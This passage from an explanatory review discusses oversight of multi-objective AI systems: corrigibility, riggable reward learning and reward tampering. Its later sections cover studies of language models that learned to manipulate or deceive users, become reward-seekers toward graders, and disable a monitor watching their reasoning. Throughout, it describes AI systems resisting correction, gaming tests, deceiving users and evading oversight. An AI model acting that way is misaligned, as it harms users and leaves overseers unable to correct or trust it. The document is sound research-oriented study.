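Serving many people can also be technically difficult. One approach treats each stakeholder's satisfaction as a separate objective, so a system that serves thousands of people would have thousands of objectives. Another uses shared objectives, such as safety and cost, and gives each stakeholder their own function for scoring results. This keeps the list of objectives short, but someone has to learn each stakeholder's function. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing system that combined many values and many stakeholders in this way.

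### Overseeing a system more capable than its overseers

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that their approach may not work with a superintelligent system. Such a system might be motivated to deceive its overseers and very good at it, or its reasoning might be too complex for people to understand. They still think it is better to attempt oversight than not to, and that a multi-objective system would be more transparent than a single-objective one. They don't claim this would be enough to make a superhuman system manageable, and they call for careful ethical consideration of research towards one.

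Their argument supports oversight, but it doesn't show that a system under oversight is safe enough to use. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes expects the usual routine of training a system, watching it and fixing its faults to work for a while and then fail, because a system that plans well enough can treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle to plan around. For example, it could hide its intentions until it has copied itself elsewhere. The review-and-adjust cycle is one such routine. Separate objectives make an honest system's faults easier to diagnose, but the overseers still need to be able to see what the system is doing and replace its policy.

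Control also depends on whether the instructions are really the overseer's own. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a proposal called corrigibility, under which an agent must follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A system that exactly follows the trade-off weights a person sets meets the first requirement, but it could still fail the second if it had inappropriately influenced that person.

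## When does a system gain by influencing the choice?

Whether a system gains by influencing its overseer depends on how training scores it. If training scores it by trade-off weights that it can't affect, it gains nothing by trying to influence them. If training scores it by its present weights and it can foresee that someone will replace them, it gains by preventing the change. If training scores it by weights that someone chooses later, it gains by steering that choice.

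### Weights fixed before the run

In weight-conditioned PPO, the randomly drawn weights usually stay the same for a whole episode. Suppose the delivery robot could persuade its selector to care about different things, but the time this took lost it one point on each objective. Persuading the selector and then running policy A would give (9, 0) instead of A's (10, 1). Persuasion doesn't change the weights used in the score, so it lowers the score by exactly one point at every weight, and training discourages it.

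This protection covers only the weights. If the selector could also end a run early, the robot might still gain by persuading them not to. The protection also lasts only as long as training works this way. For example, a company that later retrains the robot on customers' ratings is scoring it by what people think after dealing with it.

### Weights that are about to change

Suppose the weight on task is 0.8, so the robot runs A, and the town is about to lower it to 0.2, which would make the robot run E. By the current weights, each run of A scores 8.2 and each run of E scores 2.8. With ten runs left, keeping the current weights would score 82 and accepting the new ones would score 28. If the robot blocked the town's message, it would lose one point on each objective once and score 81.

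A robot that uses its current weights to plan all ten runs, and predicts that the new weights would change its behaviour, therefore does best by blocking the message. This is true even if it places no value on keeping its weights. The robot would gain nothing by blocking the message if it planned only to the end of the current run and the weights could change only between runs.

### Weights chosen afterwards

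The following derivation is original and does not come from a published paper, but it needs only the scores of the robot's five policies. At a weight w on task, the best score the robot can get is

U(w) = max(1 + 9w, 6 + 2w, 7 − 3w, 7 − 4w, 10 − 9w)

As in the search over corner weights, the best score U is convex, meaning its graph can only bend upwards, so its highest value lies at an extreme value of w. U is 10 at w = 0 and at w = 1 but 7 at w = 0.5, so a selector with moderate preferences is the hardest to score well with.

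Now suppose that the selector starts at 0.5, and that training scores the robot by whatever weights the selector holds at the end.

| What the robot does | Result | Score by the final weights | Score by the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs B | (8, 6) | 7 | 7 |
| Runs A | (10, 1) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Persuades the selector to care only about deliveries, then runs A | (9, 0) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Persuades the selector to care only about safety, then runs E | (0, 9) | 9 | 4.5 |

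Persuasion raises the robot's score from 7 to 9. But running A without persuading the selector would have given more deliveries and more safety than running A after persuasion, so nobody with fixed weights would want the persuasion. Under the selector's original weights, it lowers the score from 7 to 4.5.

With this penalty for persuasion, the robot gains by persuading the selector from any starting weight between 1/9 and 8/9. It gains equally from moving the weight to either extreme, but only because both objectives have a top score of 10. If an engineer recorded safety on a scale of 0 to 100, the best attainable score would be 100 at w = 0 and 10 at w = 1, and the robot would gain most by making the selector care only about safety.

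The range of policies matters too. The robot gains by persuading this selector because it can serve every weighting. A robot that could only run B would score 8 − 1 = 7 after persuading the selector to care only about deliveries, which is no better than before.

With any number of objectives, the best weighted sum is highest when all the weight is on one objective. Switching to the Tchebycheff score doesn't remove the problem. With an ideal of (10, 10), the smallest shortfall at w = 0.5 is 2, from B, while persuading the selector and then running A leaves a shortfall of 1.

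The derivation assumes that persuasion works and that the robot can discover this, so it shows what the score rewards but doesn't establish what a robot would learn to do.

### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given the full history h of what the system did and observed. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it produces,

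Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the run onwards. Here ξ is the system's initial beliefs about its environment. If the average depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the environment alone determines the reward function and the system's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

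Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals it, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, though it can still change the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose banking and its higher reward by asking the mother.

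Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. These are the same numbers as the robot's (10, 1) and (9, 0).

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system maximising reward under an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward. For any riggable process, the candidate rewards can be relabelled so that the best strategy makes such a choice.

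An unriggable process can still reward a system for manipulating it. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the program can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program does best by swapping the goals and then losing.

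Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the claim that choosing weights after training keeps people in control, since anything that happens before the choice can influence it. But a system gains by rigging the process only if its score depends on the outcome. A robot trained on independently drawn weights may well be able to influence the person who later chooses its weights, but its training never rewarded it for doing so.

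### Designs that remove the gain

One remedy is to score the system by a choice that it cannot influence. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that reward. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward. An agent told to maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on can't change its reward either, because a note it writes itself is no evidence of what people would have written.

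For the delivery robot, this means using the weights the selector would have chosen if the robot had followed a harmless default policy. If those weights are equal, the robot scores 4.5 by persuading the selector and running A, and 7 by running B, so it no longer gains by persuading the selector.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this counterfactual learning in a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer determined the correct reward. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Without an answer, it still gave the two careers equal weight, so it took the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Its correct reward was −0.1. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and got 0.9.

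*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several designs using causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from the system's actions to everything they affect, and from there to the reward. The system can earn reward by influencing the selector only if the selector lies on a path from an action to the reward, and even then a gain is not certain.

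In their example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its program rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the program if the robot passes by, and the robot can also change the settings itself by driving over certain squares. The table shows what the robot would do under each design if it planned perfectly.

| Design | Best strategy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise whatever the program pays | Change the settings, then collect both rocks and diamonds | Rewards tampering |
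| Use the current program and allow for later changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks | Resists correction |
| Use the current program and plan as if it will never change | Collect diamonds after the user's correction | Doesn't protect the user's ability to correct it |
| Treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants | Visit the user early, then collect diamonds | Someone must specify how reliable each piece of evidence is |
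| Use the program that a safe default policy would have led to | Predict the correction and collect diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

Weight-conditioned training already comes close to the third design when the weights stay fixed for a whole episode, because the network learns to act as if its current weights will last. Such a robot wouldn't block new weights, but it might take a shortcut through a tunnel where no message could reach it.

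Treating corrections as evidence of the user's preferences gives the system a reason to keep the user informed and able to respond. It can also give the system a reason to seek information in ways the user dislikes, such as forceful questioning. Nobody can learn from data alone how reliable the user's corrections are, because the user's true preferences are never observed. If the designer misjudges that reliability, the system may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

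The counterfactual design avoids that problem, but it has to predict what would have happened in the default world. It can also miss what people learn from the system. For example, if the robot's deliveries reveal a dangerous crossing and the selector raises the safety weight in response, the robot may not adjust to the change if it is still scored by the weights from the default world.

These conclusions assume that the diagrams are right, including their assumption that the reward settings don't affect the world directly. If pedestrians could see the robot's reward weights and gave way to a more careful robot, the robot might have a reason to change its weights even under a design that otherwise removes the gain.

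### A bonus for accepting changes

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies a goal so that the system accepts changes to it. The system first gets a free option to refuse any change. Blocking a message then becomes pointless, because refusing it costs nothing. The method next estimates Q(s, a, refuse), the total reward that the system could expect under its original goal if it took action a in state s and refused changes. The new reward is

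R′(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R′(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

where δ is a small bonus. The system considers only this immediate reward when it chooses an action, though the estimate inside it looks far ahead. With a bonus of 0.5, the robot that was about to receive new weights faces these choices:

| Choice | Value under the present weights | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the message alone and refuse the change | 82 | 82 |
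| Block the message | 81 | 81.5 at most |
| Leave the message alone and accept the change | 28 | 82.5 |

The robot now does best by accepting changes. It also has no reason to provoke them, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept a change, whether or not one arrives.

Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone sends a change, and that no other goal with this property leads to better performance on the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't reward the system for having that goal, that the rest of the world reacts to the system's actions in the same way whatever its goal, and that every way of blocking a change reduces performance at least slightly.

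The transformation addresses resistance to new weights, but it doesn't fix a score that depends on persuasion. If the original goal is to earn a user's approval, the estimate Q includes any approval the system expects to win by flattery, so the system gains as much from flattery as before. Hudson also warns that if a system accepts every authorised change, whoever controls the channel can turn it towards private interests.

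Hudson asked three language models to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this plan. When their instructions described passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of cases. When the instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%. The models cheated in 87.0% of cases with the first set of instructions and 92.2% with the second, so they became easier to stop but no more honest. Hudson didn't train these models on the goal, so the experiment tests how they follow a description of it. In two small grid tasks where Hudson trained agents, the transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large bonus for accepting changes did about as well on one of them.

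### Changes of mind that people endorse

A design that removes all influence would also remove influence that people want. For example, the city split its pollution objective after seeing a map of the area around a school, so the system's results changed the city's priorities. To distinguish this from manipulation, someone has to decide which of a person's preferences should count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a version of the Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change, partly because of the system. In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him conspiracy theories gives a positive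 total from the third step onwards.

They compare eight rules for whose preferences to use:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Changing the person early can pay off later |
| The person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's initial preferences | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
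| The preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and some unwanted influence still pays |
| The preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The present preferences, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One version of the person that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose the version |
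| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last rule resembles Pareto dominance, with possible versions of the person in place of objectives. It is the safest rule, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction, because the sceptic and the believer disagree about every recommendation.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may not determine the correct rule. If we kept Bob's numbers but replaced the conspiracy theories with maths lessons that a pupil hates at first and later loves, many people would side with the later preferences. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat both cases alike, so choosing a rule involves a judgement about which changes are legitimate.

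People often help each other through changes of mind without a general theory. A defender of adjustable weights could point to this, and it makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic. It supports careful decisions in particular settings, but it doesn't give a designer a formula to build into the training score.

### Influence in trained systems

A system with an incentive to influence people may not do so. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a training setup gives a system an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward. The system may never learn the behaviour because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on a different strategy. A system can also manipulate people without this incentive, for example by imitating manipulative text.

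Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations from the current model, then trained it to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

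The experiments used four settings. In one, users with problems such as addiction asked for support. In another, users asked the model to book something, and the booking tool failed without their knowledge. In the third, users were undecided about a harmful action, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. In the fourth, they asked about politics. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, but within a few rounds it behaved harmfully in every setting. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

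The setting with undecided users is the closest to one where the score depends on a later choice. The simulation gave users who took the harmful action a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users took the action. In the other settings, the model mostly learned to please people as they already were, or to hide a failure from them.

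Williams and colleagues also tested the support setting with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful answers. The model learned to treat those users differently and behaved normally with the rest, because it had notes on each user that revealed traits such as gullibility. In follow-up tests with half the users vulnerable, it could also learn from subtler cues, sometimes with slightly more difficulty.

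The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, made little difference to the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change.

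The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from simulated users, and the researchers decided which answers those users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users with such habits would be enough to produce the effect. The 2% result supports this if the system can identify those users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a slower form of influence called preference laundering, in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. The paper argues for this possibility but does not test it in an experiment.

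In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and instructed them to stay truthful. Harmful content became more common after training in nine out of ten comparisons. On social media, the Qwen model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the Llama model also won more often on social media, and its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so more persuasive posts didn't have to be less accurate.

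El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the Llama model before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the skill it had learned from simulated customers carried over to real people. Its rate of false claims about products rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so extra false claims can't explain most of the gain.

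## What happens when a system predicts what the chooser wants?

A system can affect the choice of trade-off without persuading anyone, by predicting what a person wants and acting on the prediction. This is often welcome, because few people want to set weights every time they use a robot. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a general framework for systems that read their user's reactions and switch policy by themselves, as the apologising agent described earlier does.

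### Reading a reaction

The system starts with a default policy, or with a guess based on what it knows about the user. Someone who asks a question aloud, for example, probably wants a short answer. After each run, the system records the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a wordless sound, and turns it into a number ζ. One rule that Harland and colleagues suggest for updating the estimated preferences is

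Δᵢ = αᵢ ζ (Rᵢ − Iᵢ) − τᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change in the weight on objective i, Rᵢ is the run's reward on that objective, Iᵢ is an ideal reward, αᵢ sets the step size and τᵢ is a threshold. ζ is scaled so that 0 is an average reaction and 1 is a typical distance from the average.

Suppose the delivery robot runs A, which scores (10, 1), with weights of 0.8 on task and 0.2 on safety. Let the ideal be (10, 10), α be 0.05 and the threshold be zero. The user looks displeased, so ζ = −1. A falls 9 short of the ideal on safety, so the weight on safety rises by 0.45, while the weight on task stays the same. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the robot switches to B.

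The rule assumes that people are unhappiest about the objective with the largest shortfall, so it works less well when the user dislikes something else. Suppose this user now frowns because parcels arrive late. B falls short of the ideal by 2 on task and 4 on safety, so each frown adds 0.1 to the task weight and 0.2 to the safety weight. After eight frowns, the rescaled weight on task falls below 4/11 and the robot switches to E, which makes 1 delivery instead of 8.

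Harland and colleagues want the system to interpret reactions in context, using the result of the run, what other people usually want in that situation and its history with the user. Their framework assumes the system can identify the cause of a bad reaction, which is the hardest part of the problem. They also suggest a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries adjustments and learns which get better reactions in each situation. It might learn that more safety never pleases this customer. But it would also be scored by the user's reactions, so it could raise its score by changing those reactions instead of serving the user better.

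The threshold also causes a problem, because the rule as written subtracts it even after a neutral reaction. If the thresholds are equal, every weight falls by the same amount, and rescaling then makes the largest weight larger. A practical version would presumably ignore small changes instead.

Once the system has new weights, it can switch directly to the best policy for them in the set, or move one step along the front towards that policy. Harland and colleagues expect small steps to seem more stable to the user but to take longer when the user wants something very different. Neither approach trains a new policy, so if the system misreads a frown, it can only choose behaviour that the set already contains.

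### Who does the reviewing

In the review-and-adjust cycle, a person looks at what the system did and picks another policy. In Harland and colleagues' version, the agent does both. This could save a lot of effort, because the system would ask no questions, whereas the Amsterdam traffic experts had to answer a series of them. Harland and colleagues also expect spontaneous reactions to be less biased than answers to questions, and the system to remember each user's preferred policy. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, so we can't tell from it how large these benefits would be.

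The person gives up some control in return, because they no longer see the alternatives and may not notice that the policy has changed. Someone who got used to late parcels and stopped frowning would look satisfied to the system. The system also learns only from the reactions of people it can observe, so a self-driving car that reads its passengers' faces would learn little about what pedestrians think of it.

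Harland and colleagues concede several of the drawbacks. The system has to behave badly before it can correct itself, and a correction may not make up for the harm. Users also change their behaviour as they get to know the system, so each adjustment fits the previous interaction better than the next one. A system that supervises itself may hide its problems, or find ways to get good feedback without serving the user. Harland and colleagues suggest that the system explain its updates and make amends where necessary. Explanations would give users something to object to, although reading them would use up some of the effort the system saves.

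They still think some correction afterward is unavoidable, because no system can know a new user's preferences with certainty. They recommend predicting preferences as well as possible beforehand and adapting only where the prediction fails.

### Choosing what looks best

Predictions can mislead a chooser even if the system has no incentive to mislead. Suppose a system has 100 candidate policies, and each one's apparent quality is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the best-looking candidate appears about 3.5 units better than the mean but is only about 1.8 units better. Half of its apparent lead is error, because error contributes as much as quality to the differences in appearance.

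This matters when the chooser compares the winner with something familiar. If the current policy is known to be 2.5 units above average, switching to the winner appears to gain 1 unit but on average loses 0.7.

A larger menu widens the gap, as the figures below show. In the last column, each candidate also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault where it looks 10 units better than average but is 5 units worse, much like the delivery robot that looks perfectly safe because it covers its collision sensor.

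| Number of candidates | How good the winner looks | How good it is | How good it is with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −5.0 |

Without the faults, searching more candidates still leads to a better choice, although the chosen candidate falls further short of its prediction. When faults are present, a search through 1,000 candidates will probably include a faulty one, and the chooser will pick it.

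Repeating a test helps with random errors. If the chooser tested all 100 candidates twice and averaged each one's results, the winner would be about 2.05 units above average. If the chooser instead used those 200 tests to try 200 different candidates once, the winner would be about 1.94 units above average. But repeating a test doesn't help if both tests share a flaw. For example, a covered sensor records no collisions however often the robot runs.

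A system that shows a user three policies may have picked them from thousands by predicting which ones the user would like, and the user may not know how many candidates there were. The same selection happens during training whenever an algorithm keeps the policies with the highest estimated values. The user then sees only a few policies, but their estimated values are inflated by selection from the full set.

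### Behaving well for a grader

A system that can work out how people judge it may deliberately make itself look good. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores answers during training, a safety test or a monitor that watches the model in use.

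*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Most cases are harder to spot, because a reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards doesn't reliably distinguish the two either, because some models treated such a prompt as a test and chose whatever they predicted the testers hoped to see.

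Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

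gap = rate(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

where rate is how often the model's answers have feature f. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The documents had to put the two authorities in conflict because a helpful model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In fourteen sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to every authority in the documents.

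Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

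The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the models could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

If a selector tested the late checkpoint while it expected the grader to reward honesty, they would see a model that nearly always kept its promises. Changing the trade-off weights wouldn't reveal the problem if the model also adjusted its behaviour to each test. Correcting the model may not remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour might only update the model's beliefs about what graders reward in particular situations, so regular reviews would teach it what reviewers notice. A model with a different aim could also comply during training to protect that aim, which would look the same as obedience.

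### How strong the evidence is

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The researchers who trained these models had also judged that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5.

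They also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, which may explain this.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

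vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up, since they had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably. But the failure to replicate could equally mean that reward-seeking depends on the details or the amount of training. For now, there is clear evidence that it grew in one large training run, and little evidence on how common this is.

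Grading can also cue bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. It cheated on similar tasks. Elsewhere it refused harmful requests as often as ordinary Claude, but it agreed to some of them when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

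### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If a habit makes success more likely, training tends to make it more common. Suppose answers that involve reasoning about the grader succeed 60% of the time, others succeed 50% of the time, and each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its success rate. The odds that an answer involves such reasoning then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so the reasoning would spread from 1% of answers to half of them in about 25 rounds if its advantage lasted that long.

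*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the general principle with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and changes in the trait as it is passed on. The experiment trained a model on school maths problems for 20 steps and tracked three of its internal features. A feature's initial correlation with the reward was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker, although the size of the change differed between features.

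Varied tasks give general habits an extra advantage. If a training budget of 100,000 attempts is split evenly across 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets 10,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 tasks, it gets 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards gets all 100,000 either way.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, models this idea mathematically. On each attempt at a task, the system uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to that task. Practice improves whichever one it uses, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. In simulations, reward-seeking could take over even if it was rare at first, if the tasks were varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be.

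This result assumes that reward-seeking gives better results on average at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills. The post calls some of its simplifications unrealistic, including the assumption that progress on a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach to the same task. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied tasks favour general skills, many of which developers want.

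*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to help developers find and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common. Such measurements could also test arguments like the one about varied training.

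### Do announced weights encourage it?

Weight-conditioned training varies the reward from one episode to the next. Behaviour that suits only one weighting gets little practice, while reading the weights and doing whatever they reward works every time. Training therefore teaches the system to base its behaviour on what will be rewarded. This is one of two conditions in Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, and the other is that the system represents its grader. A small network that steers a truck probably has no concept of a grader, but a large language model that reads "0.8 helpfulness, 0.2 harmlessness" in its prompt may well recognise the weights as a scoring rule.

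In training, the grader always uses the weights in the prompt, so following the user's weights also earns the highest score. If the model later sees signs that the grader uses some other rule, it would still follow the user's weights if it had learned to follow the user, but not if it had learned to seek reward.

This concern is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not test models trained on random weightings. Varying the weights on the same tasks may also have less effect than varying the tasks.

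There is also a good argument that announcing the weights reduces reward-seeking. Reasoning about the grader helps most when a model has to infer what the grader rewards. If the prompt states this fully, a model that does what the user asked will succeed as often as one that reasons about the grader. In the earlier example, both kinds of answer would succeed 60% of the time, so reward-seeking would not spread.

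That argument holds only if each reward measures the goal its weight is meant to control. If a delivery robot figures out that it can cover its collision sensor, it scores well at every weighting, so reasoning about the grader is useful even when the prompt states the weights clearly. Learned reward models leave similar gaps, as with the long, repetitive answers in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments.

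The experiment by Qi and colleagues raises the further possibility that a model trained with weights in every prompt might treat them as a sign that someone is grading it. Users would then get the behaviour that training rewarded, including any cheating, whenever they set the weights. But weights that appear in both tests and ordinary use wouldn't help the model tell the two apart, so tests would be more likely to reveal the cheating.

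Højmark and colleagues' method could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one model on random weightings and another on a fixed weighting, using the same tasks and amount of computation. They could then give some copies of each model documents in which the grader follows the user's weights, and give other copies documents in which the grader ignores those weights and rewards only helpfulness. If random weightings encourage reward-seeking, the model trained on them should change its answers more when the documents change, even with the same weights in its prompt.
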